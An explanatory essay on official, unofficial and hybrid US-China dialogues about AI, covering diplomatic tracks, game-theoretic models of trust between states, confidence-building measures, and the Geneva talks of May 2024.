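# Hybrid Formal and Informal AI Dialogue and Trust Between States

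## Official, unofficial and hybrid talks on AI

Governments discuss artificial intelligence in official meetings, where ministers and diplomats speak for their states. Researchers, former officials and company executives from the same countries also meet, usually in private and without authority to commit their governments. A hybrid dialogue combines the two. Its advocates argue that it builds working relationships and some confidence between rival states, and most of the cases they cite involve the United States and China.

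One such meeting was the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, held in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Its hosts were the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which runs the party's foreign relations, and the Asia Society, an American non-profit organisation. About 40 people took part, according to Xinhua's *China, US hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). They included staff of Chinese government departments, local governments, think tanks and universities, and American business and foreign-policy figures such as John L. Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees. They discussed AI alongside trade, healthcare and food security. The day before, the American delegates had met Wang Huning, a member of the party's seven-man top committee, which is access that private citizens seldom get. According to Feng's *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue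 held in Beijing* (2026), they told him that the two countries should guard against risks such as those from AI.

It is hard to tell how much the meeting achieved. These accounts come from Chinese state media, and they call the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a stock phrase that Xinhua also used for trade talks a month later. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) repeated a claim that earlier rounds had produced concrete proposals, but named none. The series began in 2023, and more than two years passed between the second round, in June 2024, and the third. The two governments had already announced an official dialogue on AI safety in May, as a US diplomat noted in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, so the August meeting cannot have given them the idea.

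### The tracks

Diplomats sort talks into numbered tracks by how close the participants are to government. Track 1 talks are official, and the participants speak for their governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial, and the participants do not represent governments but may have close ties to them. For example, when the China-U.S. Senior-level Track Two Dialogue met in New York in February 2026, the Chinese delegation included a former deputy governor of the central bank and a former senior official of the party's foreign-affairs office, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Da Wei Attends the Third Meeting* (2026).

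Track 1.5 talks bring together non-officials and officials, who often take part in a personal capacity. An official speaking in a personal capacity does not commit their ministry, which can later disown the remark. In June 2013, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) took such a delegation to Beijing for talks on avoiding crises in East Asia. It included a former national security adviser, a retired chief of naval operations, and serving Pentagon and State Department officials. The institute said it wanted to get past "intractable official government statements".

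*Track Two Diplomacy* (Fraser, 2012) follows the Canadian scholar Peter Jones in also applying the term "Track 1.5" to meetings where non-officials attend under something close to instructions from their governments. By that definition, a professor who brings a ministry's talking points makes a meeting Track 1.5, though the other side may never know where those points came from.

This blurs the boundary between Track 1.5 and Track 2, which also falls in different places in different countries. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of Track 2 meetings, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties on average than their American counterparts. They pointed to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer of AI models that is funded by the central and municipal governments and arguably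 has no American equivalent. They did not think this was a reason to exclude anyone, but it does affect how much Chinese participants can say and how Americans should interpret what they say. The Beijing dialogue of August 2026 had a similar imbalance. Feng opens by mentioning government officials from both countries, but the detailed list of participants includes officials only on the Chinese side.

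"Hybrid dialogue" is the wider term for any arrangement that joins official talks to less formal exchanges with non-state participants, in one event or in linked ones. Non-state participants, or non-state actors, are any participants other than governments, such as companies, universities, think tanks and civil society groups. A Track 1.5 meeting brings officials and non-state participants together in one room. Linked events carry ideas from one meeting to another, so the two groups don't have to meet. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on the US National Security Council, gave an example of linked events in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). She said that after direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries broke off in 2022, American officials used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about how to resume them, then took the results back into formal negotiations.

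### Who speaks, who hears and who is bound

Talks on AI differ in whether the participants speak for a government, whether the public learns what happened, and whether the result binds anyone. These are separate matters, so knowing that talks are official or unofficial is not enough to tell whether they are public or binding, as four meetings on AI illustrate.

| Meeting | Do participants speak for governments? | What is public? | Does the result bind anyone? |
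|---|---|---|---|
| US-China economic talks, New York, September 2026 | Yes | That AI came up, but not what the two sides said about it | The negotiators could make commitments; they announced none on AI |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, Beijing, August 2026 | Some do | Hosts, topics, some names and parts of the keynote speech | No |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of closed meetings of scientists | No | Joint statements | No |
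| AI summit in Seoul, May 2024 | Some do; companies and civil society also attend | Declaration and company pledges | Politically, not legally |

The scientists in this table told the public more than the governments did. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the New York talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the AI part one sentence, which records only that it took place. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recounts that the scientists' group published a statement in Beijing setting out specific "red lines", including AI systems that replicate themselves autonomously and systems that deceive regulators.

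Official talks do not necessarily produce binding results either. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new official dialogue would meet by November, and the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They issued separate texts rather than signing a joint one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in trivial ways. The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council wrote of AI and promised it "in November".

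A Track 2 meeting still cannot bind a state, however distinguished its members, because nobody can commit a government without its authority. But companies can make their own promises. In Seoul, sixteen AI developers pledged, among other things, to publish frameworks for handling severe risks by February 2025. After the deadline, a civil society group found that six had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part, and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

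Organisers can also choose how much of a meeting to make public. They can decide separately whether to disclose that it happened, who came, what they discussed, who said what, and what they concluded. The most common compromise is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute that wrote it. Under the Rule, participants may use what they heard, but may not reveal who said it, where that person works, or who else attended. For example, a researcher who hears a proposal for an AI incident hotline may write about it, but may not attribute it to a named general or to "someone from the defence ministry".

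The Chatham House Rule offers less confidentiality than many people suppose. It protects speakers' identities but lets participants share what was said, which is useful if the meeting is meant to get ideas into government. Hosts who want to keep the content secret need a stricter arrangement, and Chatham House itself sometimes holds events off the record for this reason.

### From "track two" to AI companies

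The practice began before it had its current name. In the early 1960s John Burton, a scholar and former senior Australian diplomat, concluded that officials should not be invited to talks about a deep conflict, because they would come to defend positions. According to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), he looked instead for "influentials", people close to power who did not make the decisions. They would know official policy without being bound by it, and could take new ideas home to decision-makers. Burton tried the method on a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, though how much it contributed to the outcome is still debated.

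The term "track two" came from Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, who first used it in print in a 1981-82 *Foreign Policy* article written with the psychiatrist William D. Davidson. Montville reasoned that if official diplomacy was track one, unofficial efforts could be track two. He first described the interaction as "strategically optimistic, based on best case analysis", and assumed that appeals to good will and reasonableness could ease a conflict. By 1987 he was more careful. In *Track Two Diplomacy*, Montville quotes his later formulation, in which such talks are "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments and help official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view.

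In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Peter Jones says the word "diplomacy" in "track two diplomacy" is probably unfortunate, because almost none of the participants are diplomats and their talks cannot replace official ones. He also doubts that any definition will cover every case. The definitions used here are therefore working ones, and an organiser's own label for a meeting is weak evidence of its type.

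Burton and Montville wanted outsiders in talks on political conflicts for their freedom to think. Another reason to invite outsiders to talks on AI is that private firms build most of the systems under discussion. Industry developed nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, from the New York University research centre CIC. Governments negotiating over missiles own them, but a frontier AI model whose testing they negotiate over is, at least on the American side, a company's product, and that company's staff hold much of the information the governments need.

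According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, company leaders now attend meetings of the G7 group of rich democracies, and a new body, the AI for Good Global Commission, pairs chief executives with heads of state. Companies also make their own diplomatic proposals. In September 2026, American AI firms called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but NPR reported that the proposal was poorly received in China.

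### The argument in five premises

Advocates of hybrid dialogue usually make the case for it in a sentence or two. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues with non-governmental experts "can help build trust, foster innovative solutions, and create consensus". Karman Lucero wrote in Project Syndicate in 2024 that the first formal US-China talks on AI, held that May, had shown that no grand bargain was near, and that unofficial channels between experts could achieve much more. Some people who run such talks claim less for them. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told NPR that they can buy time and prepare the ground, but need support from both governments and will not solve the largest problems on their own.

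Spelled out, the argument needs five premises.

1. Private talk yields information that official talk does not. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who joined several Track 2 discussions on AI in China in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly there because they need not reach a consensus that would become public. Official talks on AI have a poor record on this point: the diplomat writing in ChinaTalk recalled past efforts that turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

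2. Researchers and companies add knowledge that officials lack. They may know what a model can do, how reliable a safety test is, or whether a proposed limit is technically workable. If governments already have this knowledge in-house, the case for inviting outsiders rests on candour alone.

3. What participants learn reaches governments. The argument could survive the failure of either premise above, since candour and expertise each give participants something worth passing on. It cannot survive the failure of this one. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told NPR that years of quiet Track 2 talks made possible the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He took part in Track 2 talks on military AI himself, so his is an informed view but not a disinterested one.

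4. It changes how states judge and treat each other. Trust, in the sense that matters here, is one state's belief that another will not exploit its restraint, held strongly enough to act on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals about its use of powerful AI, argues that diplomacy, Track 2 included, can give an adversary information that updates its beliefs. The paper also concedes the main difficulty, which is that talk is cheap. A government that plans to break its word can offer the same assurances as one that plans to keep it. Dialogue can also carry on for years without trust. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the think tank's account of its own Track 2 dialogue with Chinese experts, "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has sustained the talks.

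5. Organisers can keep the harms smaller than the gains. Guest and colleagues list several ways for a dialogue on AI safety to backfire. Participants might pass on technical insights that help a rival build more powerful systems, or come away more interested in the race than in its dangers. Critics at home might accuse them of improper dealings with an adversary, and so weaken the very people who argue for caution.

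## What it means for one state to trust another

A state needs to trust its rival only when restraint carries a risk. Suppose the United States and China are each considering whether to forgo some military use of AI, such as letting software select targets without a person's approval. Each would prefer that both forgo it, but a government that does so alone may end up at a disadvantage.

People often say "trust" when they mean shared interest. Both governments want to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. Each can work on that by testing the models its own companies build, and gains something even if the other does nothing. This kind of cooperation needs little trust because neither side relies much on what the other does.

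Predictability is also different from trust. If Washington is certain that Beijing will break a promise as soon as it benefits from doing so, Washington can predict what Beijing will do but doesn't trust it. Predictability is still useful, because governments that know roughly what to expect are less likely to panic. CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's security-studies centre, presents more predictable policy as a benefit of official AI talks between two countries that it describes as short of mutual trust.

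States use verification when they lack trust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, under which the United States and Russia monitored each other intensively. A government that can count the other side's missiles has less need to guess at its motives, but it must still believe that it has found all the missiles.

### A game of restraint

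The standard formal account of trust between states comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. *Introductory paper* (Wheeler, 2008) quotes his 2005 book, which defines trust as the belief that "the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own ...". Mistrust is the belief that it prefers to exploit. Trust in this sense concerns what the other side would rather do once you have cooperated, not whether it is friendly or honest in general.

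A small game shows how this works. Two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The numbers below are invented and show how much one state values each outcome.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p has to be above 2/3.

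That condition is demanding, even though mutual restraint is the best outcome in the table for both states. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to restrain should still race, because its expected payoff is 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from restraint. If both governments reason this way, both race and get 2 instead of 4, although neither wanted to exploit the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states restrain and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each believes the other will do.

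The probability p is a forecast of a rival's conduct, whereas Kydd's trust is a belief about its motives. The two can differ because a well-meaning rival may race out of fear of you. If trustworthy states restrain themselves only 80 percent of the time for this reason, and untrustworthy states never do, you would have to be at least 5/6 sure of your rival's good motives before the chance of restraint reached 2/3. Washington therefore has to believe both that Beijing has good motives and that Beijing thinks tolerably well of Washington.

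### Signals and cheap talk

Governments revise their beliefs on evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. Say Washington thinks it a coin-flip whether Beijing is trustworthy, a belief of 0.5. Beijing then does something that 80 percent of trustworthy states would do, but only 20 percent of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 are trustworthy and 40 of those send the signal. The other 50 are untrustworthy and 10 of those send it. Trustworthy states therefore account for 40 of the 50 signals, and the belief rises to 0.8:

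(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If trustworthy states always restrain, this is enough for restraint in the game above.

Now suppose that Beijing declares its commitment to responsible AI, and that 90 percent of states of either kind would declare the same. Trustworthy states make 45 of the 90 declarations, so the belief stays at 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if Beijing repeated the declaration at ten more meetings, because both kinds of state are equally likely to make it.

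The costly signal also achieves less with a suspicious government. One that starts at 0.2 moves only to 0.5 and needs a second, independent signal of the same strength to reach 0.8.

A signal of trustworthiness is informative if untrustworthy states find it harder to send. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who took a series of steps, often unilateral, to disengage the Soviet Union from Europe. A leader planning to expand would have needed what those steps gave up. A rough equivalent in AI might be advance notice of a very large training run, because a government that hoped to surprise its rival would lose the most by giving it.

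Kydd's model has two rounds, and the first is a test. If its stakes are too low, a hostile state will cooperate to lull the other side, then cheat in the second round, when more is at stake. If they are too high, even a well-meaning state will not take the risk. Kydd argued that two well-meaning states can always find stakes in between, however suspicious they are at the start.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired the players at random and made each one "benign" or "hostile" by setting what that player could earn. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which ranged from one in three to two in three. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second.

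As Kydd predicted, a cooperative move was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the opening stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 percent. Benign pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the opening stakes were in the middle.

But the effect was much weaker than in the model. When players began with low trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. Initial suspicion seems to be harder to overcome than Bayes' rule implies. Students playing for a dollar a round are poor proxies for national security officials, who might do better or worse. Still, the researchers had designed the experiment as an easy test for the theory, which makes the shortfall harder to dismiss.

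### When good opinions do not help

All of this assumes that a trustworthy state would rather not exploit its rival. If the table instead gave racing while the other side restrains a value of 5 rather than 3, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would then be worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for every possible value of p. Even a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would race. Helping the delegations get to know each other better cannot help here, because neither side is mistaken about the other.

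Repetition can give states a reason for restraint. Suppose the two states expect to face the same choice repeatedly, and each will race for good if the other ever does. Restraint yields 4 in every round, while cheating yields 5 once and 2 in every later round. With these numbers, restraint does at least as well as cheating as long as the chance of another round is always at least 1/3. Fear of retaliation sustains this restraint, and Kydd does not count that as trust.

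Repetition can't deter cheating if the first cheat settles the contest, as some strategists expect with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. States then have to rely on verification. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing too, the cheater gets 2 instead of 5. If the probability of catching it in time is q, cheating yields 5 − 3q on average, which is less than the 4 from cooperating when q is above 1/3. Nobody knows the real numbers, but this calculation shows why even imperfect inspection could be worth having.

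Researchers disagree about which of these games the United States and China are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their view, racing makes strategic sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, but on that assumption the race is also more likely to start a war, end with nobody in control of the system, or give a few people unchecked power at home. They conclude that each state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

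One of their examples shows how much then depends on beliefs about the rival. The United States puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as the disaster. It therefore builds, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China building at 5 percent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause, where racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad each state thinks it would be to lose control of the system. If both fear that loss enough, they are in the "Trust" world, where each wants a joint pause but is afraid of pausing alone. If they fear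 it less than they fear each other, they are in the "Preemption" world, where racing is the only stable outcome. States that are nearly level are especially likely to end up there. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited.

For anyone organising a dialogue, the most useful part of this model is that governments act on the danger they perceive. Scientists who convinced both governments that a system might escape control could change the payoffs and move the two states out of the Preemption world, without improving either state's opinion of the other. This is different from building trust, but it is arguably a more promising job for researchers than vouching for their governments' intentions.

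### Bonds between leaders

Nicholas Wheeler thinks Kydd's account leaves out what is distinctive about trust. His 2008 paper draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who distinguished predicting that someone will not harm you from trusting them to do what is right. Self-interested actors keep a promise only while they have no better option, so Wheeler thinks an account based on self-interest cannot explain trust.

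A defender of Kydd can reply that his trustworthy states value mutual restraint above exploitation, so they are not tempted. The objection is stronger when the payoffs can change. A state that values mutual restraint at 4 and exploitation at 3 today may value exploitation at 5 after a technical breakthrough, and in AI such changes can come within months.

Wheeler's own theory, set out in his book *Trusting Enemies* (2018), concerns individual leaders. They must first be open to the idea that the enemy is acting out of fear, and that their own side's actions may be feeding that fear. They then meet face to face, pick up cues about each other's sincerity, and come to see each other as human beings with compatible interests. In the full version of this process, a leader stops calculating the risk of betrayal altogether. Kydd holds that signals produce trust, whereas Wheeler holds that a leader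 has to trust the sender before he or she can read a signal of peaceful intent correctly.

Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) debated the theory with Wheeler in *Roundtable XI-4*. Only one of Wheeler's three main cases, the United States and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, produced both a bond and an agreement. Janice Gross Stein thought the conditions were so demanding that the theory might be elegant but largely irrelevant. Her counterexample was Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who flew to Israel in 1977. Sadat and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely. Yet in Stein's view the visit convinced most senior Israeli leaders that Sadat wanted peace, and a durable treaty followed after two years of hard bargaining. Wheeler replied that Begin had not been convinced and that the treaty needed American mediation.

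Stein's other example was Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. Trump said of Kim in 2018, "I do trust him", but their second summit failed and North Korea resumed missile tests. Wheeler thought it too early to judge whether the bond was real. He also raised the possibility of "fake bonding", in which one leader feigns warmth to extract concessions. This seriously weakens his theory as a guide to action, because a leader who has stopped calculating risks is especially easy to deceive.

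Wheeler's account of the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, does offer some support for less formal contact. The two did not bond at their first two meetings, which were formal, but did at the third, a private lunch in September 1998. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) models how such bonds form, using four ingredients from the sociologist Randall Collins: physical presence, barriers to outsiders, a common focus of attention and a shared mood. A closed AI workshop could supply all four. But Wheeler's cases concern heads of government, and they give little reason to think that a bond between two professors would affect what their governments do.

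### New governments and overruled officials

Changes of leadership are a problem for both theories. For Kydd, a signal is evidence only about the leaders who sent it. Suppose Washington puts the probability that the present Chinese leadership is trustworthy at 0.8, but sees an even chance that new leaders will replace it before an agreement takes full effect, and would start again at 0.5 with them. The probability that whoever is then in power is trustworthy is 0.65, just under the 2/3 Washington needs. Beijing has the same problem with Washington more often, because of US elections.

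A bond between leaders is even more fragile, because it ends when one of them leaves office. George H. W. Bush inherited good relations with Gorbachev from Reagan, but had to form his own judgement of him. He came away from their 1989 summit in Malta with a favourable view of Gorbachev. But as Wheeler told Jervis and colleagues, Bush kept weighing the risks for months, and in early 1990 doubted Gorbachev's assurance that there would be no violence in the Baltic republics.

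The other difficulty arises when colleagues overrule an official whom the other side trusts. Vajpayee and Sharif had a peace process under way in 1999 when Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, wrecked it by attacking India at Kargil. Wheeler calls this "capacity vulnerability". You may be right about a leader's intentions and integrity and still suffer because he cannot deliver. Kydd's basic model treats each state as a single player, so it needs an extra term for the leader's ability to deliver. If Washington is 80 percent sure that its Chinese counterparts mean well, and 80 percent sure that they could make their own military comply, the chance of restraint is only 64 percent, which is again too low.

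Wheeler has a name for the problem, but Kydd's approach handles it better because the calculation can include doubt about capacity. It also suggests that foreigners in a dialogue should try to find out how strong an official's ministry is, since an official's sincerity is poor evidence of what the state will do if the ministry is weak.

### Confidence-building measures

States that do not trust each other can still take limited steps, called confidence-building measures, to avoid misreading each other. These became common during the Cold War and include direct telephone lines between capitals, invitations to observe military exercises, exchanges of data on troop movements, and rules for encounters between warships at sea. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that they differ from arms control because they aim to reduce risk through openness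 and cooperation instead of agreed limits on weapons.

An early attempt to adapt them to modern AI was a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held in 2023, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, recorded the measures it came up with:

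- crisis hotlines;
- sharing reports of AI incidents;
- published documents, such as "system cards", that describe what a model can do, its limits and its test results;
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content;
- joint exercises in which experts attack a model or rehearse a crisis;
- sharing datasets and safety tests.

Companies could carry out many of these measures themselves. The measures appealed to governments because they are usually voluntary and easy to change, and can start small.

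The workshop participants also saw the weaknesses. Nobody had settled what counts as an AI "incident". Outsiders cannot easily check a system card, and a rival has reasons to exaggerate or play down what its models can do. A hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One explanation was that Chinese officers thought such channels made the United States feel freer to take risks. Another was that nobody wanted to report bad news to their superiors.

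"Confidence-building" covers two different effects. Some measures provide evidence about motives. A hotline provides very little, since a hostile state would also willingly install one, while regular disclosure of sensitive projects could provide more. Other measures reduce the harm from misjudging a rival. If early warning raises the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1 in the first game, the chance of the rival's restraint needed to justify a government's own restraint falls from 2/3 to 1/2. A government that was 60 percent confident of its rival's restraint should now hold back, even though its opinion of the rival hasn't changed.

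Later proposals arrange the measures in stages. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe one such path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration by the US and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The two governments would then set up secure channels between senior officials, make confidential yearly disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, and give advance notice of major training runs. They would wait until after these steps to negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking how each side uses its AI chips.

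This resembles Kydd's advice to start with modest stakes and raise them. But Scher and his colleagues do not assume that the early stages will create enough trust for the later ones. They make verification central to the final agreement because, they say, the parties do not trust each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* relies more on confidence. It recommends regular exchanges between technical experts in government agencies, and treats red lines as a possible topic only after gradual confidence-building has restored "a minimum level of trust".

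Recent proposals for early steps are mostly modest. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, for example, suggests shared definitions, routine exchange of information, and procedures for notification and for consultation after an incident. The incident channel that the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to set up in September 2026 is a similar step.

### Mutual interest without mutual trust

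David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue with Chinese experts for seven years, said that mutual interest, not mutual trust, sustains it. He said both governments fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the two countries will stumble into a war neither wants. He also thought it significant that this concern had lasted from the Biden administration into Trump's. That is some evidence that a shared interest survives a change of government better than a bond between leaders does.

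Mutual interest can do much to advance talks when each side gains from acting regardless of what the other does, as with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but it is not enough when one side could take advantage of the other's restraint. In the first game, both states have a strong interest in mutual restraint but may still race. Edelman's account therefore explains why the two countries keep talking better than it explains how they might come to limit a military use of AI that both find valuable.

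States in such a relationship can still build trust, but only about particular acts of restraint. Washington might come to believe that Beijing will give notice of large training runs, because Beijing has done so several times when silence would have been more convenient, while continuing to distrust it over Taiwan. A dialogue can help by working out which acts the other side would recognise as a real sacrifice and who would have to approve them, but the governments themselves have to carry them out. Organisers should not count every rise in trust as a success, because if one side intends to exploit a pause, a good dialogue should make the other more suspicious.

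## Why people say more in private talks

A dialogue can change what one government believes about another only if someone in it reveals something new. The argument for hybrid dialogue starts from the claim that people do this more readily in private. Several features of private talks could explain why, and a meeting can have some of these features without the others.

### Reasons for candour

A negotiator who bargains in public is also performing for people at home. Suppose an official can propose a compromise on AI testing, with an 80 percent chance of agreement, or make a harsh demand, with a 40 percent chance. If the official values an agreement at 10, the compromise is worth 8 and the demand 4. Now suppose that voters or superiors are watching and would punish any sign of softness, at a cost of 5. The compromise is then worth only 3, so the official makes the demand, without thinking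 any worse of the other side. (The numbers are invented.)

In *Open-door or closed-door?*, Stasavage (2004) built a game-theoretic model in which representatives who bargain in public are tempted to take overly aggressive positions. This makes a breakdown more likely, although openness also helps the public hold them to account. He found support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over whether national parliaments should debate in public, and in a recent dispute over opening up the European Council of Ministers, where EU governments bargain over laws.

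Fingleton and Raith reached a similar result in a different way in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*. In their model, negotiators want to look skilled at judging what the opponent wants. When superiors can watch the whole negotiation, unskilled negotiators bargain harder than they would in private, to pass for skilled ones. They have less reason to do this when superiors see only the result.

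In *Backstage behaviour?*, Naurin (2007) compared business lobbyists in more and less public settings in Sweden and the European Union to test two theories about the effects of publicity. One predicted that publicity would civilise lobbyists by making them appeal to the public interest. The other predicted that it would hinder problem-solving and drive the sides further apart. His results favoured the second theory, but not completely. For a book on the same theme, *Deliberation behind closed doors*, he put scenarios to lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm and read previously confidential lobbying letters. He found that lobbyists had to adapt to the norms of the forum even in private.

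The same probably holds for an AI workshop. People who accept an invitation to discuss shared dangers know that their hosts expect them to do so, and they may want to be invited again.

Lobbyists and parliaments are not much like rival states discussing weapons, but governments in trade disputes are somewhat closer. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of World Trade Organization disputes, notes that governments seem to settle more readily in private, though its own argument is that private deals can disadvantage other countries. However, all of this research is about bargaining, and two governments can reach an agreement while hiding a lot from each other. The research is better evidence that privacy makes people more flexible than that it makes them more truthful.

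People outside government, such as professors, can also explore an idea without conceding anything. An official who asks "what if we gave notice of large training runs?" hints that notice might be acceptable, and the other side may treat that as the starting point for its next demand. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue with Chinese experts, said that such talks explore ideas for where policies might overlap, not the policies themselves.

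Governments have what Edelman called "total deniability", meaning they can disown an idea that leaks or proves unpopular at home. He compared this to a UN group of cybersecurity experts in which he took part for years. The experts tried to reach common understandings, which governments could then adopt or reject. But because nobody has to stand by what they said, a listener may not know whether a remark was a real opening or just one professor's opinion.

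People in private talks also have more time. Edelman said that people in government can't spend it on "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every element. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a long-running series of talks on military AI whose American members include Jack Shanahan, the retired general. The two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons for some time, and saw how their definitions differed only after both had written them down. Even the word "system" caused confusion, because the Chinese term seemed to translate as "platform".

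The same group used role-play to move from principles to practice. In one exercise, a weapon from one imaginary country kills a pilot from another, and the first country says that its algorithm went wrong. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this. A military could show that the death was an accident only if it had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency. One American participant, a former senior official, called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". The group then worked on standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

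Unofficial participants also don't need to agree on a text for publication. Samm Sacks gave this as one reason the talks she joined were candid. Groups that choose to publish joint statements, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, give up some of this freedom.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI had some of these advantages too, but by most later accounts they went badly. The delegations met in private in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. US officials told reporters beforehand that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables", according to Breaking Defense (2024).

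Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to the ministry's statement, as translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, he brought officials from the agencies for science, economic planning, industry and internet regulation, and from the party's foreign-affairs office.

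The Chinese analyst who writes Geopolitechs noted that Beijing had not put its arms-control department in charge, although that department negotiates on global AI governance. The analyst inferred that China saw the meeting mainly as a way to manage relations with Washington, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans saw it as a professional exchange about AI risk.

The two sides' aims differed accordingly. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, whereas the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Four people who attended similarly told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about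 runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. American officials had already ruled that subject out the day before the meeting, when they stressed that US policies were not up for negotiation, as Martina and Hunnicutt of Reuters reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The Chinese side also suggested joint research projects, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), but US officials were unlikely to accept them.

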